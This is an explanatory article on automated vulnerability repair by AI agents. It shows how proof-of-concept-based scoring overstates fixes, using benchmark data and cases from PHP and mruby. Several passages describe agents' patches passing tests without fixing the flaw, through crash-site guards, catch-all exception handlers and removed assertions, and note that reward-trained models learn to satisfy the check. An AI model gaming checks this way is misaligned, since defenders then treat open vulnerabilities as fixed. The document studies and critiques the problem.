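# Gameable repair scores and claims that AI strengthens cyber defense

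## How AI systems write security fixes and how the fixes are scored

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to write fixes for security flaws in other software. The best results now come from AI agents, which are language models that can read a codebase, edit its files and run commands. To test an agent, researchers give it a set of known flaws and count how many it fixes. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 200 real flaws from C and C++ projects, and the best agent tested repaired 34.0% of them. By the following year the set held 300 tasks, and *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them on a budget of at most $5 per task.

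If an AI system "fixes" 97% of the flaws in a test, the value of that result for defending real software depends a good deal on the word "fixes", which has a precise and rather narrow meaning in these tests.

### A flaw in a small program

A hypothetical C program stores the seven days of the week in a list. The user types a number from 0 to 6, and the program prints the day at that position. The programmer forgot to check the number, and C does not check it either. If someone types 9, the program reads whatever is in memory where a tenth entry would be.

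The missing check is a vulnerability, a mistake an attacker can exploit, perhaps to read a password stored in memory just after the list. The result of any one run depends partly on chance. The program may print garbage or crash, meaning the operating system stops it for touching memory it isn't allowed to access.

Testers can't rely on luck to reveal a bad memory access, so developers build a special version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and reports a bad one as it occurs. The report gives the kind of error, the line of code where it happened and the call stack, which is the chain of function calls under way at that moment. The input 9 is then a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability, usually by crashing the program. It proves that the flaw is real, though a working attack normally takes more effort.

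PoCs often come from fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, such as −1, 7, 9 and 4,000,000, until one makes it fail. A patch is an edit meant to remove the flaw, in this case a line that rejects any number below 0 or above 6. Before accepting the patch, the developers run the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, for example that typing 0 still prints Monday.

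### The repair loop

Researchers were working on automatic repair well before language models could do it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 papers from 2000 to 2024 in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") and found 64 repair tools. They split repair into three steps: analysing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it.

The tools differ most in how they generate fixes. Search-based tools repeatedly alter the code until a variant passes the tests. Template-based tools fill in stock fixes, such as a check that a pointer is not null. Semantics-based tools work out which condition the flaw violates ("the index must be less than 7") and write code to enforce it. Learning-based tools, including language models, use patterns from their training to turn vulnerable code into repaired code. *SoK* (Li, Shezan and colleagues), a second survey from the same 2025 conference,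 covers much of the same material with its own taxonomy.

An agent runs all three steps in a loop. *PatchAgent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop in detail. The loop takes the sanitizer report and the codebase as input. The model has three commands: view some lines of code, find where a name is defined, and submit a patch for validation. When the model submits a patch, the system applies it, checks that the code is still valid, reruns the PoC and runs the regression tests. If anything fails, the system reports the failure to the model, which tries again until a patch passes or the budget runs out.

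Their worked example is a flaw in WASM3, a program that runs WebAssembly code, and it is similar to the weekday list. The sanitizer reported a bad read in the function Compile_BlockStat, at a line that uses a pointer named opinfo. A human expert saw from the surrounding lines that opinfo came from another function, GetOpInfo, and found that GetOpInfo looked up a table entry without properly checking the index. The expert added a bounds check before the lookup, then reran the PoC and the tests to confirm the fix.

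GetOpInfo does not appear in the report's call stack. A sanitizer reports an error when the program touches bad memory, and the faulty code may have returned by then. A plain agent with the same three commands looked at three lines around the crash, guessed, and put a check in the wrong function. Validation rejected the patch, and on fresh runs the agent kept writing similar ones. To counter such mistakes, PatchAgent tidies the report, looks up related definitions without waiting for the model to request them, corrects wrong line numbers, and shows the model its failed patches so that it will try something different. With models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 series, the system repaired 92.13% of 178 real vulnerabilities.

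SEC-bench tasks are much the same. The agent gets the vulnerable code, the sanitizer report, the PoC and the commands for building and checking the program. This is realistic, since a developer who receives a bug report often has all of this too. These materials also let the agent run the exploit test, which checks that the known PoC no longer works, as often as its budget allows before anyone grades the result.

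### The usual scoring rule

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, set out the standard rule in a few symbols. Let *C* be the vulnerable codebase, *T* its test suite and *poc* the input that triggers the flaw. The tool produces a patch *p*. Write *C* + *p* for the codebase with the patch applied. Then:

*p* counts as correct if *C* + *p* passes every test in *T* and *C* + *p* no longer fails on *poc*.

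The repair score is the share of vulnerabilities for which the system produces such a patch. For instance, *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports that its system repaired 220 of 300 instances on SEC-bench, a success rate of 73%.

SEC-bench leaves *T* out of the rule. Its grader only applies the patch, compiles the code and reruns the original PoC. The 97.3% therefore means that for about 292 of 300 flaws, the program still compiled and the PoC, a single input that the agent had from the start, no longer triggered the sanitizer.

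The regression half of the rule does real work where graders use it. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and scores a patch as

*R* = 1[exploit blocked] · 1[normal transactions pass]

where each bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Its designers needed the second factor because agents had been blocking the attack by making the contract refuse every call.

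A computer can apply the rule to thousands of patches without anyone reading them, two laboratories that apply it to the same patch should get the same answer, and it doesn't require a human-written fix for comparison. It also resembles ordinary software practice, where a change normally has to pass the project's existing tests before it is accepted. Yu, Shi and colleagues suggest that this resemblance may explain why the rule became the predominant method in the field. Similar checks are now used in training too. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, recommends execution (whether the patch compiles and passes tests) as the main reward for program repair whenever patches can be tested. A model trained on such a reward learns to satisfy the check, regardless of what the check misses.

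Failing the rule is strong evidence against a patch, because if 9 still breaks the weekday program, the flaw is not fixed. Failing a regression test is slightly weaker evidence, since an old test may require the faulty behaviour, and a correct fix will then fail it. Passing the rule is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct. Suppose the patch only rejects the number 9. Monday still prints and the PoC no longer works, so the flaw counts as fixed, but 8 and 10 still make the program read memory it should not. We call this a false pass, meaning a patch that passes the checks used for scoring without being a correct fix.

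The trouble is that security is a claim about all inputs. Shen and colleagues write the claim out as two conditions:

- **Security.** For *every* input that triggers the target error in the original program, the patched program must run without a sanitizer error. It may reject the input or handle it properly.
- **Behaviour.** For *every* input that a correctly repaired version of the program accepts, the patched program must give equivalent output and raise no sanitizer error.

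The usual rule replaces the first "every" with one input and the second with whatever the project's tests cover. If the weekday program reads a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Seven are valid, and the exploit test tries one of the others, which the agent has already seen. Any practical test has to use a sample, because nobody can run a real program on every input, but a single input is the smallest possible sample.

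The tests in *T* can also be incomplete. The rule assumes that they specify everything the program is meant to do, which Yu, Shi and colleagues think is unlikely even for mature projects. Many projects have no usable tests. When Hu and colleagues assembled Vul4C, a benchmark of 144 vulnerabilities in 23 C and C++ products, they could collect working test cases for only 11 of the products, leaving 68 vulnerabilities with tests and 76 without.

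Exploit tests also limit which flaws can be included, because each test needs a PoC. Hegedűs, Massacci and Scandariato (2025), in a survey of ways to generate exploits, point out that PoCs are often unavailable and take time and expert knowledge to make. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 vulnerability records, of which 4,836 had sufficient documentation and 898 had sanitizer reports. Their system reproduced and verified 200. Of its three stages (build the program, get a working PoC, prepare a fix), the PoC stage failed most often, succeeding only 39.4% of the time. SEC-bench also covers only flaws that memory-safety sanitizers can detect. Its scores therefore don't directly measure how well an agent repairs flaws such as a missing permission check, which would let the wrong person in without corrupting any memory.

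### Other ways to grade a patch

Researchers have several alternatives, and some of them combine two or three.

Similarity metrics score a patch by how much of its text or structure it shares with the developers' own fix. They are cheap and need no PoC, but code can look right and do nothing. Hu and colleagues took four learning-based tools whose creators had evaluated them by comparing code sequences, and put the generated patches back into the actual programs. One of the four, VulRepair, wrote 4,050 candidate patches for 81 vulnerabilities. Only 507 compiled, and not one of the 81 vulnerabilities got a patch equivalent to the human fix. (These tools are older than today's agents, so the result bears on the metric more than on what AI can now do.)

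Static analysis examines the patched code without running it, by rescanning for the flaw or trying to prove that the code meets a safety condition. Hu and colleagues find that its rules are often too limited, and that the number of possible paths through a program quickly grows too large for the analysis to follow.

Maintainer tests are those that a project's developers added with their own fix. They typically start from the PoC and check that the program handles it as intended, whereas the exploit test checks only for a failure.

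Variant exploits are different inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, such as 8 and 10 in the weekday program. Graders usually find them by fuzzing.

Output comparison runs the patched program and a trusted repaired version on the same harmless inputs and looks for differences.

In expert review, people read the patch, usually next to the developers' fix, and judge whether the two are equivalent. Yu, Shi and colleagues call this arguably the most accurate method. But it is expensive, and studies of general-purpose repair tools typically review only a sample of the patches.

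Hu and colleagues scored a semantics-based tool called VulnFix by both the standard rule and expert review, and got a test pass rate of 96.0% and a success rate of 10.4%. The rates differ mostly because they have different denominators. VulnFix wrote patches for only 25 of the 135 vulnerabilities, and 24 of those 25 passed the tests, which gives the 96.0%. The reviewers judged 14 patches equivalent to the human fix, and 14 out of all 135 vulnerabilities gives the 10.4%. The rest of the gap comes from the 10 patches that passed the tests but failed the review.

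## How a patch can stop the known attack and leave the flaw

Anyone who read the false pass in the weekday program, a patch that rejects only the number 9, would see that it leaves the flaw in place. Real false passes often look like careful code. A bug in PHP and another in mruby show how such patches come about and what harm they can do.

### A faulty condition in PHP

PHP is a language for building websites, and its range() function makes lists. For example, range(1, 5) gives the numbers from 1 to 5, and range('a', 'e') gives the letters from a to e. The two ends can also be of different types, as in range(9.9, '0'), where the first is a number and the second is a digit written as text. PHP's developers explain in a design document that a digit in quotes makes the function read both ends as numbers, so this call should have counted down from 9.9 in steps of 1, but it crashed.

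Yu, Shi and colleagues use this bug, issue GH-13094, as their main example of a false pass. Inside range(), each end gets a type code: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for ordinary text, and 7 for a single digit in quotes, which could count as either. In simplified form, the code was:

```c
if (start_type >= TEXT || end_type >= TEXT) {   // TEXT is 6
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * TEXT)       // is one end a number?
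        goto make_number_list;
    low  = first_character(start);
    high = first_character(end);
    /* ... make a list of letters ... */
}
```

The program adds the two codes as a shortcut for checking whether either end is a number. The codes for two pieces of text add up to at least 12, so a smaller total means that one end must be a number. But 9.9 has code 5 and '0' has code 7, which add up to exactly 12, so the call reaches the part of the program that handles letters. The program then looks for the first character of 9.9. A number has no characters, so the program treats the number's bytes as a memory address and reads whatever is there.

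The maintainers replaced the addition with the question it was standing in for:

```c
if (start_type < TEXT || end_type < TEXT)
```

The AI-written patch left the addition alone and put a check just before the two reads:

```c
if (!is_text(start)) throw_error("argument 1 must be a string");
if (!is_text(end))   throw_error("argument 2 must be a string");
```

This patch stops the crash and PHP's existing tests still pass, so the standard rule counts the flaw as fixed. But range(9.9, '0') now ends in a fatal error instead of returning ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The maintainer test makes this call and checks for those ten numbers, so the patch fails it.

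The patch is hard to fault on security, because both unsafe reads are in one place and the check covers them whatever the input. It also doesn't break any call that used to work, since it rejects only calls that already reached the unsafe read. However, users never get the list that PHP is supposed to return.

### A wrong number in mruby's compiler

mruby is a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler turns a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine (VM) then carries them out. The two parts share a convention for passing arguments to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array, puts the array in a single slot, and leaves the VM to unpack it.

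Shen and colleagues trace a flaw known as CVE-2022-1276 to a place where the compiler breaks this convention. In one kind of assignment, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra slots. Thirteen ordinary arguments therefore make 15 in total, and the compiler should pack them. The code checked for the wrong number:

```c
/* compiler */
if (ordinary_args == 14)       // wrong: 13 already makes 15 in total
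    pack_into_array();
```

With 13 ordinary arguments, nothing is packed into an array, but the VM still receives a count of 15. It therefore treats the first argument as the packed array and reads memory it shouldn't. The sanitizer reports the bad read in the VM, long after the compiler made the mistake.

The maintainers corrected the condition in the compiler. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2022-1276*, lists their change under gen_assignment, a function in the compiler's code generator. The AI agent added a check in the VM, at the point of the crash:

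```c
/* virtual machine */
if (count == 15) {
    if (is_array(args[0]))     // the agent's check
        args = contents_of(args[0]);
}
```

After the patch, the PoC's assignment to part of a string no longer causes a crash. But the agent added a check to only one of the several VM routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes the bad read. The check also passes if the first argument is a real array. The VM then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program continues with the wrong data and no error message.

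### Open holes and broken features

Both patches pass an exploit test, but they leave a defender in quite different positions. The PHP patch fixes the vulnerability, but the patched program behaves incorrectly. The mruby patch also gets some behaviour wrong, and it leaves the vulnerability in place.

A patch that leaves the flaw open is in one respect worse than no patch, because the team marks the flaw as fixed and moves on. If the project is open source, attackers can also read the patch to learn roughly where to look. A patch that closes the flaw but breaks other behaviour helps attackers much less. Users may well notice the mistake and complain, for example, that a file won't open, which makes it easier to discover. But if the developers respond by removing the patch, the original flaw returns.

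How often each failure occurs depends on the system. In *CONTRAFIX*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read every patch from two systems that passed SEC-bench's checks. One system was their own, ContraFix, running GPT-5-mini, and the other was the strongest rival in their comparison, AgenticRepair, running GPT-5.2. The annotators didn't know which system had written each patch. They agreed on 84.8% of the labels at first and settled the rest by discussion.

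| System | Patches that passed | Correct | Incomplete or specific to the PoC | Valid behaviour broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix | 184 | 107 | 44 | 33 |
| AgenticRepair | 150 | 47 | 22 | 81 |

ContraFix produced more than twice as many correct patches as AgenticRepair, but also twice as many that passed while leaving related paths to the flaw unprotected. Almost four in five of AgenticRepair's false passes were of the other kind, patches that stop the attack by rejecting or changing something legitimate. Each patch got one label, so a patch with both faults, like the one for mruby, counts only once. A single figure for "false passes" would hide this difference from a defender choosing between the two systems.

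Automated repair tools produced faulty patches that passed the tests even before today's agents. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci cite an earlier review of ten patches that had passed the tests, all by a learning-based tool called SeqTrans. Four were correct, three fixed the vulnerability but introduced functional errors, and three didn't fix the vulnerability. Ten patches are too few to estimate how often either failure occurs.

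### Recurring patterns

The most common pattern in PatchBench's failures is a local guard, a check placed at or near the line that crashed. Shen and colleagues examined 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original PoC but failed stricter checks, and 41 were incomplete guards of this kind. The shares were similar for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (47 of 87) and for OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). In rdkit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where it overflowed. With other inputs, the same bad values reached different arrays and overflowed those.

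Sometimes the agent writes the right guard but adds it to only one of the paths that need it. In GPAC, a media toolkit, several functions update the same table of samples in a video file, and all of them rely on the table being in a valid state. Liu and colleagues describe how ContraFix added a check to the function that appends a size, because the PoC went through it. The functions that append a chunk or update a sample needed the same check but didn't get it. The changed lines are correct, so a reviewer who looked only at them could easily approve the patch.

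A check can also be too broad. OpenJPEG reads a type of image file whose header gives a width, a height and a maximum value, on one line or several. To block a malicious file, ContraFix's patch rejected every header that didn't have all three values on the current line, including valid headers that spread the values over several lines. Shen and colleagues saw this mistake less often than the opposite one, a check that fits the PoC too closely.

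A patch can also stop an attack by deleting the code that contains the flaw, along with a feature people need. nDPI is a library that identifies network traffic, partly by extracting details from TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. An agent called Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracts those details. A security team that monitors its network with the patched library would lose information it relies on. Deletion can still be the right fix in other cases, such as removing the second free when a program frees the same piece of memory twice.

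An agent can keep a feature and still corrupt its output. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, which eventually caused an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the loaded model had a different layout and number of faces.

Some patches stop the PoC from triggering a failure without fixing the flaw. One example comes from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and fix flaws. A patch can wrap the entry point of a Java program in a handler that catches every exception, Java's signal that something has gone wrong. The program then carries on past almost any failure, including the one in the PoC. Another example is to recompile a C program with hardware memory protections switched on, which can suppress the PoC without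 changing the faulty code. The team writes that its own agents avoid both tricks, but it calls a patch that passes the PoC only "likely correct" because such patches are possible.

Yu, Shi and colleagues found similar tricks in patches that had passed even the maintainer tests. Some patches allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a bad index would fall harmlessly within it. Others removed an assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition the programmer relies on is false) or changed a variable just before it so that the check would pass. Of the 1,702 patches that passed those tests, they classified 172, about 10%, as using such tricks.

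A patch could also stop the PoC and leave the flaw in two other ways, though none of these researchers counted them. The first is to filter out particular characters. Suppose a website inserts a visitor's text into a database query without properly separating it from the query's code, and the PoC contains a quotation mark. A patch that strips quotation marks stops the PoC, but it also turns O'Brien into OBrien, and an attack that needs no quotation mark may still work. The second is to limit how many times a loop can run. If a malformed file makes a program loop forever, a patch can stop the loop after 1,000 rounds. The program no longer hangs on the PoC, but a legitimate file with 1,200 records loses the last 200, and the patch doesn't fix whatever kept the loop from advancing. Hu and colleagues observe that human developers often prefer to refine the loop's condition.

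### Why agents patch the crash site

In mruby, as in the WASM3 example, the faulty code has finished running before the crash, so it doesn't appear on the sanitizer's call stack. The agent's most specific clues are a file name and a line number in the VM, but the flaw is in a different part of the program.

Liu and colleagues add that the usual materials show an unsafe run but not what a correct run would look like. The agent learns where the bad value caused harm, but must work out where it came from and which values would have been fine.

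The repair loop does little to correct this. A check at the crash site is often enough to stop the PoC, and once the PoC stops working and any regression tests pass, the agent gets no further feedback that would prompt it to keep looking. Yu, Shi and colleagues found high rates of false passes for null pointer errors and for overflows on the stack, a region of memory that holds a function's temporary data. They suggest that models habitually apply the textbook fix in these cases, a null check or a bounds check, without tracing the error to its earlier cause.

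Shen and colleagues found that on SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol edited a function on the crash stack. That is usually the right area, because the developers' own fix was on the stack in 208 of the 300 tasks. In the other 92 tasks, the developers fixed the flaw somewhere off the stack, but 64% of the agent's patches still edited a function on the stack and passed.

Even the 64% measures only location, and a patch in an unexpected place can still be correct. The same caution applies to a count by Yu, Shi and colleagues, who sorted 1,250 patches that had passed the standard rule but failed the maintainer test. They labelled 515 of them "incorrect root cause", meaning that the patch changed a different function from the one the developers changed, so the 515 is not a count of vulnerabilities left unfixed. Another 680 were in the right place but violated the program's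 specification, as in the PHP example, and the remaining 55 failed because of poor coding practice.

One of the 515 is typical of the label. Python's interpreter crashed when a program deleted a required field from a class and then created an object of that class. The crash occurred in a general-purpose function that checks whether a collection contains an item, and the AI tool added a null check there. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it stops if the field is missing. Both patches prevent the crash, but the AI tool's patch still lets the program build invalid objects, which may cause errors in other code.

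Better evidence can make an agent less likely to put its fix at the crash site. ContraFix makes small changes to the PoC until it has one input that crashes and a similar one that runs safely through the same code, then compares the values inside the program. For another mruby flaw, 62 arguments fitted into the available memory and 63 did not, from which the agent inferred that it had to ensure enough space before the first access. Comparing inputs this way raised the system's average score on SEC-bench from 48.0% to 74.8%, and Liu and colleagues then raised it to 91.8% by adding a memory of past repairs. But an agent that finds the right condition for one path can still miss other paths that need it, and the final system's patches include the 44 incomplete ones in the table above.

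### Symptom patches as a stopgap

Symptom patches have a reasonable defence: a proper fix can take weeks, and in the meantime a crude patch may be much better than nothing. Hu and colleagues make this argument about semantics-based tools, which identify the condition a flaw violates. They write that even when such a tool's patch is wrong, it can serve as a temporary mitigation, and developers can turn it into a valid fix with minor changes.

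One example is CVE-2017-6838, a flaw in the audio library audiofile. The human fix checks whether a buffer size is too large and, if so, limits it so the program can continue. VulnFix's patch tests an equivalent condition but makes the program exit instead. A developer can keep the condition and replace the exit with a less disruptive response.

The argument works here because the patch blocks every input that the human fix would have handled specially. Its only fault is that the program then quits. That is a nuisance in a tool that converts one sound file at a time, but on a server that processes files for many people, it could let anyone shut down the service by uploading a bad file, which is itself a security problem.

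By this standard the PHP patch is a decent stopgap. It covers both unsafe reads, it gives a clear error message, and the calls it rejects weren't working anyway. The mruby patch is a poor one, since an attacker can get around it by switching from strings to arrays. It would still stop someone who copied the published PoC, which might be useful for a day or two if the team knew the patch did nothing more.

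That proviso matters more for AI agents than for VulnFix. Hu and colleagues were writing about tools built to find the violated condition, but the most common failure in PatchBench is a guard that covers too little. A team can use a patch as a stopgap only if somebody has checked which inputs it blocks and kept the ticket open for the real fix, and they have no reason to do either if the system reports the flaw as repaired.

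## How far repair scores fall under stricter automatic checks

Several research groups have run patches that passed the exploit test through stricter checks, and scores fell by a third to nine tenths. Only the size of the drop is informative, because an extra check can't raise a score. The drops combine patches that left the vulnerability open with patches that broke the software's features.

### Meta's early results

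In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing. Meta tested a basic patch generator on 113 of the simpler flaws. The generator gave a language model the functions on the crash stack and prompted it to rewrite one of them. It repeated this until the program compiled and no longer crashed on the proof-of-concept input, or until it ran out of tries.

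Meta then applied two further checks. It fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes, and it compared arguments, return values and local variables near the patched code with those in the developers' repaired version. With each model Meta used, about 60% of the flaws got a patch that passed the exploit test, but only 5% to 11% got one that also passed the other two checks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score dropped from 61.1% to 5.3%.

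A drop that steep might mean that the new checks were unfair. To find out, Meta asked security experts to review 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing. The experts accepted five. The state comparison had accepted the same five, plus seven that the experts rejected. So in this sample the automatic checks were still too lenient, and fuzzing alone had let through 39 bad patches out of 44. (Five good patches are too few to show that the comparison never rejects a good one.)

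The absolute scores are out of date. The models are several generations old, and the generator could change only one function, which had to be on the crash stack.

### Maintainer tests

Yu, Shi and colleagues published a larger study in March 2026. Their benchmark, PVBench, consists of 209 flaws from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. For each flaw, the maintainers had added a test along with their fix.

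Maintainers typically write such a test by running the PoC on the repaired program and recording what the program should do. One PoC for HDF5, a library that stores scientific data, is a short series of function calls, one of which triggers the flaw. The maintainer test makes the same calls and checks that the triggering call returns an error code. A maintainer test for Python checks that a bad call to sys.remote_exec raises a TypeError.

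Yu, Shi and colleagues ran three repair systems on PVBench: PatchAgent, San2Patch and a multi-language version of SWE-agent. They paired each system with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave each pairing five attempts at every flaw, for a total of 6,270. Of these attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that met the usual rule (passing the exploit test and regression tests), but 1,250 of those patches, or 42.3%, failed the maintainer test. Requiring patches to pass that test too lowered the overall repair score from 47.1% to 27.1%.

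| System | Model | Usual rule | With maintainer test | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |

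The lead author also led the work on PatchAgent, so the study isn't a case of researchers marking down a rival's system.

The regression tests missed all 1,250 of these patches, even though some of the projects have large test suites. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, has about 128,700 tests. Even a suite that large can lack the unusual input that exposes the flaw. If the tests had covered that input, the maintainers would probably have found the flaw earlier.

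The false passes also clustered on particular flaws. Each flaw got 30 attempts across the six pairings. For 28% of the flaws (about 59), some patches passed the usual rule, but all of those failed the maintainer test. For another 31%, every patch that passed the usual rule also passed the maintainer test. Yu, Shi and colleagues conclude that whether a flaw gets a correct repair depends mostly on the flaw and much less on the tool. If so, two agents both producing a passing patch is weak evidence that either patch is correct, because both agents may well have made the same kind of mistake.

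### Variant exploits and output comparison

Maintainer tests aren't always available, and they usually cover only a handful of inputs. For PatchBench (September 2026), Shen and colleagues generated their own inputs so they could test patches on many variant exploits and on harmless inputs.

The 213 tasks come from historical flaws in 32 projects, drawn from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible C and C++ vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed each flaw in code that was not on the crash stack. The surrounding code was altered so that an agent could not simply repeat the historical fix.

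Each task needs a trustworthy correct version for comparison, and the developers' own fix isn't always good enough. In one case from Skia, a graphics library, the change that ARVO lists as the fix only altered how the fuzzing program interprets its input. The PoC stopped working because the program now read its bytes differently, but the flaw was still there. Shen and colleagues therefore checked every developer fix by hand, discarded tasks where the fix missed the root cause, and removed unrelated edits from the rest. They call the resulting fix the reference patch.

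They then generated inputs in two ways, for ten minutes each:

- **Directed fuzzing** starts from the PoC. A tool called ConcFuzz follows the PoC's path through the program up to some decision point and then changes the input so that the program takes a different branch. This gives many inputs that run through the code near the flaw, some of which crash and some of which don't.
- **Undirected fuzzing** tries to reach as much of the program as possible, without aiming at the flaw.

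Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new variant exploits per flaw, compared with 4 for undirected fuzzing. This is one reason to doubt checks that rely on undirected fuzzing alone, such as Meta's, which spent most of its ten minutes on code unrelated to the patch.

Shen and colleagues ran each input on the vulnerable program and on the reference version. An input that triggered the reported error only in the vulnerable program went into the crashing set, along with the original PoC. An input that caused no error in either program went into the harmless set.

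A patch passes the security check if no input in the crashing set triggers a sanitizer error. To pass the behaviour check, it must meet three conditions. The harmless inputs must not cause any new sanitizer errors. The patched program must pass every unit test that the reference version passes. It must also produce the same output as the reference version on each harmless input, such as the same decoded values or files.

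Meta had compared internal state. Comparing final output is fairer to unusual fixes, because two correct programs can reach the same answer by different steps. To avoid false alarms from randomness, Shen and colleagues ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose output varied.

The researchers tested 11 agents. Three were the top systems from the AI Cyber Challenge: Team Atlanta's Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck. The other eight were general-purpose coding agents.

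| Agent | Original PoC blocked | Security check | Behaviour check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
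| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| **Average** | **83.1%** | **65.9%** | **63.4%** | **45.3%** |

The exploit test misranks systems as well as overstating their scores. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth on the original PoC but eighth once both checks apply. That puts it behind OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which blocked far fewer PoCs.

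The agents were told to fix the root cause and keep the program working correctly. But the checking commands in their instructions only compiled the program and reran the PoC, so an agent had to write its own tests to check anything more. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's score on both checks rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

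### How much of the drop is a security problem

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the original PoC in about 207 of 213 tasks, passed the security check in 174, and passed every check in 126.

Thirty-three of its patches stopped the known attack but failed on a variant. Another 48 blocked every variant the fuzzers had found but failed the behaviour check. No maintainer should merge those 48 as they stand, but most of the evidence against them is wrong output and broken features.

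Shen and colleagues summarise their results by saying that PoC-only validation inflates solve rates by 1.83 times on average. That figure divides the average score on the original PoC by the average score on both checks, so it covers open holes and broken features together. The table also gives a figure for open holes alone. This second ratio is a calculation from the table and does not appear in the paper:

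- Original PoC against both checks: 83.1 ÷ 45.3 ≈ **1.83**
- Original PoC against the security check only: 83.1 ÷ 65.9 ≈ **1.26**

Averaging the 11 agents' individual ratios also gives about 1.26, with a range from 1.17 for RoboDuck to 1.37 for OpenHands with GPT-5. The remaining factor, 65.9 ÷ 45.3 ≈ 1.45, comes from patches that passed the security check but failed on behaviour. Broken behaviour therefore accounts for more of the inflation on this benchmark than surviving exploits do.

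The right correction depends on the claim. If someone cites a PoC-only score to claim that AI patches keep attackers out, the correction is 1.26, because about one in five of the patches that stopped the PoC failed against a variant. If the claim is that a project could merge AI patches without further work, the correction is 1.83.

However, the 1.26 is probably too low. The security check covers only the variants found in twenty minutes of fuzzing, and the two kinds of failure are less distinct than the table suggests. Shen and colleagues read all 18 of the Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison and judged that none properly fixed the vulnerability. In 15 of them, the agent had changed something downstream and left the original mistake in place. The sanitizer detected no error, but the program was still working with bad data. Shen and colleagues don't say whether an attacker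 could exploit any of these, and finding out would require investigating each one separately.

Manual review showed that about 9 of the 126 Codex patches that passed every PatchBench check (7.1%) left the root cause partly unfixed. Excluding them would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

### Newer models

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) compared three Claude models on the same bugs. Shi and Xing also worked on PVBench, and the new study uses the same kind of maintainer test, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier one. It covers more languages than PVBench, with 112 bugs from 84 projects in C and C++, Go and Rust.

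All three models ran in the same open-source agent, OpenCode, with the same instructions. They got a description of the bug and the commands for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. To grade a patch, the researchers ran each PoC ten times, because some flaws don't show up on every run, and then ran the regression tests and the maintainer test.

| Model | PoC blocked | Regression tests passed | Maintainer test passed | Blocked the PoC but failed the maintainer test |
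|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The share of false passes was 43.7% for Sonnet 4.0, close to PVBench's 42.3% for models of about the same age. It fell to about a third with Opus 4.7.

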